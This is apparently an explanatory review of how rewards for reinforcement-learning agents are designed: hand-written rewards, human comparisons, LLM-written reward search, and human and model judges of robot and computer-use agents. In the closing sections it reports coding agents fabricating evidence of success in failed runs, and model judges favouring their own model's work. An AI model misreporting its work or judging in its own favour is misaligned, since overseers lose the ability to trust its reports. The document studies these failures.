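Low scores reliably identified bad rewards here, but middling scores revealed very little about how well an agent would land. Agents trained on the game's default reward land every time, although it scores only 0.62, possibly because the expert also had to choose between failures, for example preferring a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash. A reward can rank those pairs wrongly and still produce good landings. Another reward, written by a participant, gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It scored 0.73, but agents trained on it reached the pad only 17 percent of the time, perhaps because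 the reward is sparse or because it doesn't take the pad into account.

### Fitting the weights to the score

If people need dozens of attempts to raise a score, a program could do it for them. TAC itself is unsuitable for this, because it changes only when a pair switches order. A small change to a weight usually leaves it exactly the same, so a learning algorithm can't tell which way to go. Muslimani and colleagues therefore propose a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

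loss = 1 − average of [y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the two trajectories' returns under the learned reward. The label y is 1 if the expert preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 or −1, so the average approaches the TAC if there are no ties.

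The usual method fits a reward to the same comparisons with cross-entropy loss. The two losses differ most on pairs where the learned reward strongly contradicts the label. In the table, "push" is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a single pair affects the reward during training. The values are for α = 1.

| Learned reward | Cross-entropy loss | Push | Soft-TAC loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
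| Agrees with the label, by 2 points | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Contradicts it by 2 points | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| Contradicts it by 10 points | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | almost 0 |

If the expert pressed the wrong key on the last pair, cross-entropy keeps adjusting the reward to fit the mistake, while Soft-TAC stops doing so. This helps when the label is wrong, but Soft-TAC also stops fitting a correct label when the reward is wrong, because the loss can't distinguish the two cases.

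Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which also reduces a label's effect on training when the model strongly contradicts it. Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with plain cross-entropy, which lacks this adjustment, so some of Soft-TAC's advantage might disappear if the adjustment were added.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, wrong labels don't change which reward is best according to Soft-TAC. The error rate must be below one half for every pair, though it can be higher for close calls than for obvious ones. An expert breaks this condition if they can't see a collision in the video and always prefer the trajectory that contains it. The model must also be able to express a reward that agrees with every correct label. The proof assumes unlimited data and an infinitely large α. At that α, the loss has the same steps as TAC, so a program could no longer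 train on it. The experiments used α = 1.

On Lunar Lander, the researchers fitted the eight weights to the expert's 148 comparisons, ten times with each loss. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70 percent of the time on average, and those trained on the cross-entropy rewards 50 percent, but the difference was not significant. Soft-TAC did about as well as the practitioners who had seen the TAC and significantly better than the control group. All 20 learned rewards had a TAC of at least 0.80 on the comparisons they were fitted to, and most of the participants' rewards scored lower. Many of the learned rewards evidently still failed, so a high TAC does not guarantee that an agent will land well.

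The two losses also performed about equally on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Soft-TAC did better on Reacher, the robot arm, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Here the labels came from ratings that six or seven people had given in the study by Kharyal and colleagues, converted into thousands of pairs per person. With either loss, agents scored far lower than those trained on the true reward, for example about 1,000 points instead of 2,540 on Hopper.

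### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The clearest results for Soft-TAC come from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. In one experiment, the aim was to drive fast. The program learned only the weight on progress along the track, while the rest of the reward stayed fixed.

| Reward | Average progress weight | Average best lap | Unfinished laps, out of 552 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
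| Default | 1 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |

The differences between Soft-TAC and the other two rewards were significant over six training runs. Some pairs contradicted the idea that more progress is better. With cross-entropy, these pairs pushed the weight down strongly enough to cancel the push from all the others, so it stopped growing. Soft-TAC largely ignored them. A program had produced all 1,429 labels from lap times, so the contradictions weren't an expert's mistakes. The trouble must have been that a reward with one adjustable weight couldn't fit every pair.

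The rewards learned with Soft-TAC and cross-entropy ranked the pairs almost equally well, with TACs of 0.97 and 0.965, but the agents' lap times differed by seven seconds. Changing the weight on progress relative to the other parts of the reward can greatly affect the agent's behaviour while hardly changing the order of the trajectories.

In a second experiment, people watched 79 recorded races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. This time the program learned the weights for overtaking and for collisions. Agents with the aggressive Soft-TAC reward averaged 24 collisions per race, and agents with the timid one averaged 1. The aggressive agents also left the track far more often. But they didn't try to overtake more than agents with the default reward, or finish in a better place. For each training run, the researchers picked the version of the agent that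 best showed the desired style, so these figures describe selected agents. They used the same selection rule for every method.

All the timid rewards had a negative TAC, about −0.27 with Soft-TAC, which means they ranked more of the races wrongly than correctly. The program could lower the overtaking weight to zero but not below, and the fixed part of the reward presumably still gave fast races higher scores. Agents trained on these rewards still drove timidly, because removing the reward for overtaking and increasing the penalty for collisions was enough to change how they drove.

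### Trials that come close to a direct test

No published experiment seems to randomly assign people either to write a reward or to give comparisons for the same task. The Lunar Lander study comes fairly close, because practitioners chose weights by hand and a program fitted weights to comparisons. But both relied on the same expert's judgements, so the practitioners were trying to match somebody else's wishes, and they watched only 15 pairs while the program had all 148. The study also doesn't report how long the expert spent comparing, so we can't say which method took less human time.

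Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked 31 participants, most of them from an engineering faculty, to write traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated factory. They drew roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map, creating 21 rules each on average. The same participants then chose between routes in up to 20 pairs, seeing how long each route took and which rules it broke. From their choices, a program learned how much travel time each rule was worth.

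Thirty of the 31 people preferred, at least once, an alternative to the route that followed their own rules. They turned down the original route at some point for about two thirds of the journeys they saw. On average, journeys took 81 percent longer under the rules as written than with no rules, and 55 percent longer after the comparisons. People who had written more rules were more likely to accept exceptions, probably because they hadn't realised how long the detours would be.

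This is good evidence that people can write a specification and then reject its results once they see them. It doesn't show that comparisons could have replaced the written specification, since the program only adjusted the importance of rules that people had already drawn. Participants also all wrote their specifications before making comparisons, so they had thought about the factory for longer by the time they compared. The program initially treated every rule as strict, although participants had learned only that the rules were meant to "guide" the robot. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting an interpretation that nobody had asked for.

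Showing travel times next to the routes probably mattered too. Someone who could see the same times while drawing the rules might have drawn fewer rules, so a trial with separate groups would have to show both groups the times.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interactive Reward Tuning* that setting reward weights by comparing two behaviours at a time wastes people's ability to look over a whole group of candidates and spot a promising direction. Their interface shows a map of many sampled behaviours and lets the user zoom in on some of them. In tests with simulated users, it reached the best weights with fewer questions than the alternatives, but such tests can't show whether a person would find a screen full of behaviours easier to judge than a pair.

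## Language models write the reward code and people judge the result

The practitioners who tuned the lunar lander's reward by hand adjusted its weights more than 40 times on average. Since 2023, researchers have been giving this work to language models, which can write reward code from a description of the task and revise it after seeing how the agent did. Most of these systems run the same loop:

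1. A language model receives a description of the task and of the variables it can use, often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with each of them.
3. A known score, a person or another model judges how the agents behave.
4. The language model receives the winning reward with information about how training went, and writes a new set.

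*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards in the first round. The best one trained an agent that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst trained one that never succeeded. The model then received figures on how much each part of the best reward, such as the parts for reaching and pressing, had contributed during training, and adjusted the code.

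### What the language model takes over

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round for five rounds, and kept the one whose agent scored best on the task. The final rewards matched or beat expert ones, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. However, *Eureka* ran its search five times per task, so it could pick from up to 400 rewards using the same score that decided the comparison.

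*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write rewards without using a score to choose among them. Given instructions such as "push the chair to the marked position", GPT-4 wrote rewards that worked about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. It also wrote a reward that taught Hopper to do a backflip, the task for which OpenAI's team had spent two hours writing code in 2017. The Text2Reward team judged all 100 test runs successful. OpenAI had published its code, so GPT-4 may have seen it.

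With these systems, people don't have to turn a goal into a formula or choose weights, which Ma and colleagues think is the part people are worst at. Eureka improved both good and bad human-written rewards when it started from them, which suggested to them that designers usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. The generated code can also be simpler. In *Text2Touch* (2025), generated rewards for a robot hand that turns objects by touch beat a human-written reward while using about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes a language model that adjusted only the weights, based on written summaries of training. The adjustments raised an agent's success rate from 12.4 to 80.4 percent in five rounds.

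Text2Reward still needed an expert to first describe the environment as a set of Python classes, to give the model the quantities it could use. People also have to notice what the instruction left out. Someone who tells a robot to open a cabinet may not think to say that it should pull the handle instead of the edge of the door. When Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make the four-legged Ant lie down, the robot ended up on its back. After someone commented that its torso should be the right way up, GPT-4 rewrote the reward and the next agent lay down properly. The commenters saw only videos and a learning curve, not the code, so in principle anyone could do it, though in this experiment the researchers did it themselves.

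A known score can leave out the same kind of detail. Ma and colleagues also had a person guide Eureka with written comments while it taught a humanoid to run. The resulting robot was slower than the one Eureka had selected by score, but its gait looked safer and more stable. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two robots preferred the slower one.

### Comparisons that select reward programs

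If no reliable score exists, people can compare the trained agents instead. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards by changing one part of an earlier reward or combining parts of two. Evaluators watched pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, chose the better clip in each pair, and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work.

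Their choices gave each reward an Elo rating, as in chess. Every reward starts at 1,500. A reward rated 1,600 has a predicted 64 percent chance of beating one rated 1,500. If it loses, its rating falls by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the other's rises by the same amount. Rewards with higher ratings are more likely to become the basis for new ones. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a neural network that then serves as the reward. Here the comparisons only determine which programs survive, and the final reward is code that people can read.

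Ten evaluators per generation judged 20 pairs each, which makes 1,400 comparisons over the whole search. Even if people watch both clips at once, that is about 14 hours of video, compared with under an hour of labelling for most of the robot tasks in 2017. A new group of evaluators then compared the best agent from each method:

| Elo rating of the best agent | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
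| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve, people's feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, coded score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, people's feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, coded score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

On the driving task, REvolve led the expert-written reward by 178 points, which corresponds to winning 74 percent of comparisons. It led the version with a coded score by 46 points, which corresponds to only 57 percent. The expert-written reward was a strong baseline because the researchers had tried 17 sets of weights for its four terms. Changing the weights alone moved the agent's score on a coded measure of good driving from 0.26 to 0.65.

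The versions with people's feedback did better in every pairing, and Hazra and colleagues found the same when they judged the agents by the coded scores. This is surprising because the automatic versions had used those scores to select rewards. The boxes people ticked may explain the result, because they showed GPT-4 what to fix, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the comparisons. The researchers also ran each method only twice because training required so much computation. One generation of driving agents took about 50 hours to train on 16 graphics processors.

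*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) needs less human input. In each of five rounds, a person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best video and four to find the worst of the rest. Choosing among the five round winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first had a program, rather than people, make the choices using the known score. With 49 comparisons, ICPL did better than PEBBLE with 15,000 on all but the two easiest of nine tasks. But PEBBLE has to learn the task from comparisons alone, while ICPL also gives GPT-4 a description of it. In each of five runs, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback. The best of these 150 beat PEBBLE on Ant (9.35 against 8.54) and on a running humanoid (8.31 against 6.16). Much of the reduction in comparisons therefore comes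 from GPT-4's prior knowledge.

Five volunteers who had never seen the tasks then took the program's place:

| Task score (higher is better) | No feedback | People choose | Program chooses by known score | Eureka, known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Shadow robot hand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
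| Allegro robot hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

People's choices led to slightly worse agents than the known score did on four of the five tasks. They led to better agents than no feedback did on all five, though two of those gains were tiny. Each figure is the best of five runs, and runs varied a lot. The volunteers also used a newer language model (GPT-4o) than the program did (GPT-4), so some of their advantage over no feedback may come from the model.

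The case for human judgement is stronger for making a humanoid "jump like a real human", a task that has no good score. The most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would do well on any score based on leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that stayed on the ground but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. Later rewards built on this choice, and the robot learned to bend both legs and lower its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

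The judging takes little effort but a lot of waiting. Each round requires training new agents from scratch, so volunteers waited several hours between choices and a full experiment lasted two to three days. In 2017, by contrast, a contractor could answer hundreds of questions while a single agent trained.

### Six methods under matched conditions

Papers on these systems use different language models, simulators and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published a benchmark called BIRD in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. BIRD represents each method as settings of a common program, so methods that share a step also share its code.

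The researchers compared six methods, including Eureka and REvolve, on 21 tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, five used simple simulated robots such as Hopper, four involved assisting a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch, and two required a humanoid to walk or crawl. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four. No people took part in the searches, and REvolve used the benchmark's own measures of success in place of human comparisons, so its result doesn't show how useful human choices are.

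REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to a method called RDA on the humanoid ones. Otherwise, no method consistently outperformed another. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- testing the agent from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, instead of the final version
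- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring agents by task success
- keeping four turns of the earlier conversation in the prompt

With 30 tests, about one choice should look helpful by chance alone. Still, the overall result is sobering for a field in which each new paper adds components. Some of the researchers' own components made no difference.

Even feedback, the central idea of the loop, often made little difference. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, Eureka's method did about as well when it wrote all 16 rewards at once as when it spread them over several rounds of revision. Feedback helped on the other three, which were harder. Revision also did not make the rewards more like the hand-written ones supplied with the tasks, and rewards closer to the hand-written ones did not train better agents.

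### Two raters and the benchmark score

All these comparisons use the benchmark's measures of success. To find out whether a high score means good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each clip. They used one five-point scale for completion, meaning whether the robot achieved the task, and another for naturalness, meaning whether it did so in the way the rater expected.

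The two raters' completion ratings had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.83, and their naturalness ratings had one of 0.54. The gap fits the idea that people agree more easily on whether a robot finished than on how it should have moved. But both raters scored only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and a rough 95 percent interval for the 0.54 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. When a clip came up again unannounced, the raters repeated their completion rating 84 percent of the time and their naturalness rating 62 percent of the time.

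How well the completion ratings matched the benchmark depended on the task:

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation of human and benchmark scores | Average benchmark score (0–1) | Average human rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World robot arm | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated robots | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

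The two low correlations have different causes. On the assistive tasks, people were more generous than the benchmark because they had worse information. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot.

On the humanoid tasks, people were stricter than the score, which was flawed because it rewarded unnatural movement. Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned at least 75 percent of the available reward, but they flailed wildly, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers programmed two robots by hand, one to hop while facing backwards and one to rock in place. Both earned about as much reward. The correlation was also low partly because few of the robots looked any good, so nearly all the ratings were at the bottom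 of the scale and varied too little to correlate strongly with the score.

The most serious failure was a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reward supplied with the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. That reward has terms for contact force, but they evidently did not prevent this. A separate reward in the same simulator, meant to represent a patient's preferences, gave the robot a low score.

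### Force and speed in a video

A coded reward can fail to account for how a robot does a task, and people watching the robot can miss the same problem because it may not be visible. The scratching robot's reward could have penalised excessive force heavily, because the simulator calculates force at every step. Anyone told about the 3 kilonewtons would object, but a video of an arm resting on skin looks much the same at 3 newtons as at 3,000. Adding human comparisons of ordinary videos to the search would therefore not reliably have caught the excessive force.

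People get some information about force from sight, as when they guess an object's weight from its appearance before lifting it. But a fridge door and a cabinet door can swing along the same path and need quite different amounts of force to open, because friction and resistance are hard to see. *TaF-VLA* (2026) adds that a robot's hand or the object itself often blocks the camera's view of the contact.

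Speed is visible in principle but easy to misjudge. One volunteer in the study by Yu and colleagues had to pick the fastest of six running humanoids. The volunteer correctly ruled out two that were mostly spinning, then judged the others by how soon they left the picture. Because the two fastest ran in slightly different directions, the volunteer chose one with a score of 4.5 over one with 5.9. Despite this mistake, the chosen rewards reached 7.0 by the fifth round. Misjudging speed does less damage than being unable to see a force, since people could still tell very bad runners from decent ones. The researchers held no human trial for another task, in which a robot dog had to follow changing commands, because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether the dog was obeying.

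An obvious remedy is to show people the missing numbers, as the labelling interface by Lyu and colleagues did for contact force. But somebody first has to know that force matters, which brings back some of the work that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can replace the human viewer and judge far more agents than people have time for. In *RDA* (2026), such a model splits an instruction like "walk to the package and push it with both hands" into subtasks, writes a reward with a part for each, and then uses images of the trained agents to judge which subtasks they completed.

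In the BIRD comparison, RDA was the only method that selected rewards this way, and its results were uneven on the assistive and humanoid tasks. The judge received 20 images from each recording, or one for every 25 to 50 steps in episodes of 500 to 1,000 steps, so it could miss a brief contact or a sudden jerk. More images would make such events easier to catch but would not help the judge assess force.

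Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested how well force could be predicted from the internal features of 13 vision and robot-control models. They kept each model fixed and trained a very simple readout to predict the force that a sensor had recorded during the video. Most models' features showed when contact occurred but not how strong it was. On videos of people opening doors and drawers with a gripper, most predictions were less accurate than assuming the average contact force every time, and the best model explained at most 17 percent of the variation. Extra training on robot data didn't reliably help, but training on force measurements did. The study didn't test the models as judges, and a more complex readout might extract more information about force, but a judge that relies on similar features would probably have the same weakness.

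The raters' clips were also used to test Claude Opus 5 as a judge. On agents with low benchmark scores, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human raters' were, and on agents with middling scores they were slightly closer. On high-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. Some of this difference may reflect good judgment, since a judge should give a flailing humanoid a lower rating even when its benchmark score is high. But if the judge can't tell a good agent from a very good one, its choices become less useful as the agents improve, and the search may stall.

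Judges can do better when they have more than images. The researchers improved RDA with five changes, including showing the judge numerical data from the simulator. The new version came second of eight methods overall, behind a variant of itself that selected rewards by a known score. Nobody tested how much the numbers contributed on their own. The numbers help only if they include the quantity that matters, which for the scratching robot would be force.

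Someone also has to check what the judge can see. In the same study, the judge rated clips even when the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People discovered this only when they looked at the clips and rendered them again from a better angle. The researchers also found errors in some task descriptions.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model compared every pair of trained racing agents in a round, using driving data and video, and a person then commented on the winner. To save training time, the trajectory alignment coefficient screened out new rewards that contradicted the model's earlier choices. The system produced agents that could compete with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent trained on an expert-designed reward. One of the researchers gave all the comments and had to watch only one agent per round.

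## People review the work of language-model agents

Language models also act as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by clicking, typing, editing code and calling tools such as search engines or databases. Like robot designers, their developers can either write a check for the task or have someone judge the trajectory. But judging a language model's trajectory takes far longer. Contractors compared two clips of a robot in a few seconds, and five hours of their time covered a whole Atari game. For the benchmark in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five to 20 hours on a single trajectory.

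Agents' work is hard to review partly because it is long, and partly because an agent can work competently for a long time on top of an early mistake. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that work by typing commands. In the median run, the decisive mistake came at step 7, recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

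One agent in their study had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to record its work in the repository. A reviewer who saw a clip of steps 7 to 22 would have seen an agent steadily writing web pages.

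Agents can also reach a correct result through poor work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents asked to name an actor who owns a radio station. Their final answer was right, but they wasted eight rounds of searching. The agent assigned to confirm that the man is an actor reasoned that he was a software engineer, then answered yes.

### Four kinds of judgement

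Suppose an agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, give it the title "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. This is the example in the OSWorld-Pro guidelines. A reviewer could judge the work in several ways:

| Kind of judgement | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|
| Overall comparison | Which of two agents did the job better |
| Pass or fail | Whether the agent did everything the user asked for |
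| Rubric | Whether the agent met each requirement on a list, such as the title or the file name |
| Step-by-step labels | What each action was for, and whether it helped |

In an overall comparison, the reviewer gives only one answer but has to read two trajectories and weigh different kinds of faults against each other. For example, the reviewer may have to decide whether an agent that misspells the title did worse than one that saves over the original file. A pass-or-fail verdict avoids this decision because both agents fail, but it also doesn't distinguish them from an agent that never opened the file.

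The person who writes a rubric decides what matters and how much, and the reviewer only checks each item. Labelling each step requires by far the most answers from reviewers, though each question is narrow.

### Step-by-step labels in OSWorld-Pro

OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks that an agent performs on a Linux computer, mostly with ordinary office and desktop programs. In one task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet with a chart, a report that refers to it and a slide presentation that includes the chart. A language model split each task into subgoals, 9.2 on average, and people corrected the list. The team kept only tasks that have a completely clear goal and subgoals that must be done in order.

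For every step of a recorded trajectory, an annotator answered up to four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Can the agent still achieve it in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

For a click on "New Slide", the annotator would select the second subgoal, adding a slide, and mark it complete only if the slide appeared.

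The 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries, most of them from India or Nigeria. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months of experience with this kind of work, and they had passed tests of English and Linux. People with coding knowledge handled the technical tasks. The project took more than 5,000 hours, including the reviewers' time, which is over 16 hours per task, or about 18 minutes for each of the roughly 16,800 steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report what the work cost.

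At first, reviewers read an annotator's labels and commented on them. They were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give complete feedback on long trajectories. The team therefore had each reviewer label the whole trajectory before seeing the annotator's labels. If the two disagreed on more than 5 percent of steps, the annotator had to redo the work.

Annotators and reviewers agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 for the subgoal, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. The rules made some of this agreement easier. A step can target only the previous step's subgoal or the one after it, and if a subgoal is infeasible, the answers about progress and completion must be no. The team had also removed unclear tasks. The result shows that trained people can apply this scheme consistently, but they might agree much less on a looser question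 about the same trajectories.

Even with these rules, some answers depend on opinion. A menu option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a function to a program and introduces a bug, reviewers could disagree about whether the step was progress.

### Model judges on the same trajectories

The team then had language models do the annotators' job. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, received every screenshot and action of a trajectory in a single request. The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that weights yes and no answers equally even if one is rare. The middle column shows how well the human reviewer's independent labels matched the annotator's.

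| Question | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible. People called the current subgoal infeasible in 15.3 percent of cases and the model in only 5.1 percent. The model scored 61.9, which is closer to the score of about 46 that a judge would get by always answering "feasible" than to the human score. Letting the model reason for longer made it even more likely to judge subgoals feasible.

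But it was cheap. Judging all 305 trajectories cost about $250, or 82 cents each, compared with more than 16 hours of human work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then used this judge to rank agents by the share of tasks in which they completed every feasible subgoal. The judge was right about the final status of 94.1 percent of subgoals, compared with 95.6 percent for a human reviewer. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine or so subgoals of a typical task right only 57 percent of the time, and a human reviewer 66 percent. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult trajectories, so the real figures should be higher. Still, the top four agents finished within two percentage points of one another after a single run each, so their order is weak evidence of which is best.

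The step labels are more useful for showing how an agent worked. For example, Claude Opus 5 once completed every subgoal eventually but spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal, which a pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown. The team suggests that such labels could also serve as rewards, but leaves this to future work.

Judging steps one at a time is less reliable if the judge can't see the rest of the trajectory. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, a model that judged whole trajectories agreed with people's pass-or-fail verdicts on 89 percent of 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77. A version that judged each screenshot separately was more lenient and no better at telling good runs from bad. All 128 runs came from one agent, so the judge may agree with people more or less often on other agents' runs.

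### Exhausting work and high agreement

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, are sceptical about human reviews of coding agents. A reviewer has to read a long record of the agent's work and apply several pages of criteria, which they call "exhausting and error-prone". Early in the project, they had people compare pairs of trajectories. Their impression was that a model judge agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another. These trials were small and informal. The team gives no figures from them, doesn't consider them conclusive and plans a proper study.

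Two larger studies found that reviewers agreed well with each other. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI reviewed runs by agents working across several desktop programs. They marked each item of a rubric, and a run passed only if it met every item. For three of the agents, a second student independently reviewed 30 percent of the runs. The two students gave the same verdict on 89 to 99 percent of these runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88.

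The kappas are a better guide than the raw agreement rates, because most runs failed and chance agreement was high. For an agent that passed only about 5 percent of tasks, the students agreed on 98.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.86. That kappa is strong, but it depends on the few runs that either student marked as passed.

Zhao and colleagues had two people label every failed run with the step at which it went wrong and the cause. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. However, both started from the same draft, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written, so a plausible mistake that both accepted would count as agreement.

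These results are consistent with the complaint in *AgentLens*, because reviewing can be exhausting and still accurate if people know the subject, have hours for each trajectory and answer specific questions. The people in the informal trials had to combine everything into one comparison, which may be harder. None of these studies had one group compare trajectories and another label the same trajectories step by step, so the effect of the type of question remains uncertain.

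Explicit criteria also help model judges. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model recognised 18.2 percent of unrecoverable runs when it was given only the name of the task, and 28.8 percent when it was also given the main requirements. The improvement was largest, from 3 to 22 percent, for runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, which had looked like normal work when the model didn't have the requirements.

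### Similar pass rates, different passes

A model judge can pass as many runs as people do but not the same ones. Hu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5.6-Terra on 245 runs in which an agent took over a task after an earlier mistake. Their judgements matched on 90.5 percent of 4,390 rubric items. People and the model each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of those runs were passed by both.

The verdicts match on 94 percent of runs, with a kappa of about 0.73, which is good agreement by the usual measures. The seven runs that only the model passed matter more for training. If a developer rewarded every run the model passed, about a quarter of the rewards would go to runs that people had failed.

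Agents also give false accounts of their own work. Zhao and colleagues found that 26 percent of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, typically starting at about the step where the run became unrecoverable. A reviewer who reads only the agent's final report to save time would miss many of these fabrications. Hu and colleagues used a judge with an explicit rule that a claim in the final message counts only if a screenshot, action or tool output supports it.

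Model judges can also favour their own work. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare trajectories that the two models had produced. The judges picked different winners in 23 percent of 157 comparisons. In 18 percent of all comparisons each judge preferred its own model's trajectory, and in 5 percent each preferred the other's. The bias was strongest for how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the five qualities. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5's work on average.

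### From verdicts to comparisons

High agreement on pass or fail doesn't show that people can reliably say which of two trajectories is better. Suppose an agent passes 5 percent of its tasks. If we pick two of its trajectories at random, there is about a 90 percent chance (0.05² + 0.95²) that both pass or both fail, and then the verdicts can't be used to tell which is better. For an agent that passes 76 percent of its tasks, about as many as the best ones in OSWorld-Pro, the chance is still 64 percent.

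When both agents in a pair fail, reviewers have to judge them by something other than success. One coding agent may find the cause of a bug but break something else while fixing it, while another may find nothing and say so. Reviewers can disagree about which did better. They can also disagree about successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71 percent of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. One reviewer may count the error against the agent, while another may be impressed by the recovery.

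*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about comparisons. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, tests reward models, including general language models that act as judges, on 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which agents use tools to answer a user's requests.

Seventy percent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various language models. The team made the rest by introducing faults into attempts like these, for example by changing a budget or having the agent repeat a failed call. Some of these edits are small and leave the style intact, so a judge can't find the worse trajectory just by looking for shorter or messier text.

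Language models also produced the labels. Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 on a written rubric, and its score was the median. A trajectory went to further review if the judges' scores were two or more points apart or they disagreed about a serious fault, and the team discarded cases that stayed unclear. The team then paired a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one. Finally, a model compared the two directly, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if the result matched the scores.

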